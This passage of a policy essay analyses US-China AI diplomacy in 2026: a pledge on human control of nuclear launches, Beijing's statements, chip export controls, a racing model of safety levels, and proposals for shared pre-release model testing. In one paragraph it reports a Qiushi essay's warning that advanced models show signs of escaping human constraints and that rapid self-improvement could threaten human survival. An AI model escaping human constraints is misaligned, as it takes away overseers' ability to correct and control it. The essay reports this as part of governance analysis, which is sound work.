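The military pledge has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is hard to verify, because satellites can show how many launchers a country has but not whether a person or a program gave the order to fire. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a pledge. They point to the "dead hand", a Soviet system for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal most to a weaker state whose position is worsening. If so, a country that feared it was falling far behind in AI would have the strongest motive to break the pledge.

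### What Beijing says about the danger

China's leaders have talked about controlling AI for years, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favor rules that would slow the one ahead. Mao Ning's remarks on November 16 show how such talk can serve ordinary interests. When a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, she replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed groups, as China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports. The United States was trying to keep advanced chips from China, so China would have objected to the agreement whatever it thought about safety.

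An essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, published that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is harder to explain this way. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

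Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and Beijing has less reason to impress them with talk of cooperation than it has to impress foreign diplomats. So the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech at a summit. It also counts against the strongest version of the claim that American talk of an AI race silences people in China who urge caution, because it appeared after years of such talk. The pressure that the participant in Shanghai described may still exist, but the events of 2026 may have outweighed it.

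Fear of losing control of AI does not commit China to slowing down. Amodei shares that fear and still wants the United States to build powerful AI first. A step with a downside for Beijing, such as delaying a flagship model, reporting an embarrassing incident or admitting foreign inspectors, would be better evidence that it is willing to slow down.

### Talking and limiting

Warnings about China did not make diplomacy on AI impossible. Trump met Xi three times in 2026 and agreed to a dialogue, a communication channel and some undefined guardrails, while insisting that America had to win the AI race.

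None of this limits AI development. A country can exchange views, report incidents and keep a human in charge of its missiles while building more capable systems as fast as it can. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. He also used a warning about Chinese AI as a reason not to slow down, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

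American officials had other reasons to oppose binding limits. Kratsios objected to what he called a "globalist scheme of control", an objection that would apply even if China had no AI companies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology. He resisted many rules at home on the same grounds. The warnings may therefore have strengthened the opposition to binding limits rather than created it.

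Chips are also a source of friction. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Fear of a Chinese lead may not have been the only reason for the restrictions, because Nvidia's chief executive had just been forced to resign over a scandal involving him and an alleged Chinese spy.

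In the racing model, chip controls could either raise or lower safety. If they widened the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and left enmity at 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. But if they also raised enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.4, and an agreement would need perfect verification. Defenders of the controls therefore have to show that the effect of slowing China outweighs the effect of antagonizing it.

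The Cold War offers some hope that talks can lead to limits, though not quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had added to the danger during the Cuban missile crisis. Within seven weeks they also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and each side could verify compliance from outside the other's territory. They did not agree to limit missiles until 1972. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in June 1963 and 1,371 by mid-1970.

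That history suggests looking first for a limit that existing methods can check. Abiri proposes discussing next what developers must do before they release a system, and Bessent has said he also wants to discuss testing before release. The two governments could agree on a common set of tests, and each could run them on models the other's companies have released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

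Shared tests would still not amount to an agreement to slow AI development, because companies could train their next models while they waited for results, and the tests would not cover unreleased models. To slow development, the two countries would have to limit something like the size of data centers or training runs, which neither government has publicly proposed to the other.

Even the technical steps may have to wait for progress on easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), considers farm trade easier to advance than AI or chips and thinks quick results there could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.
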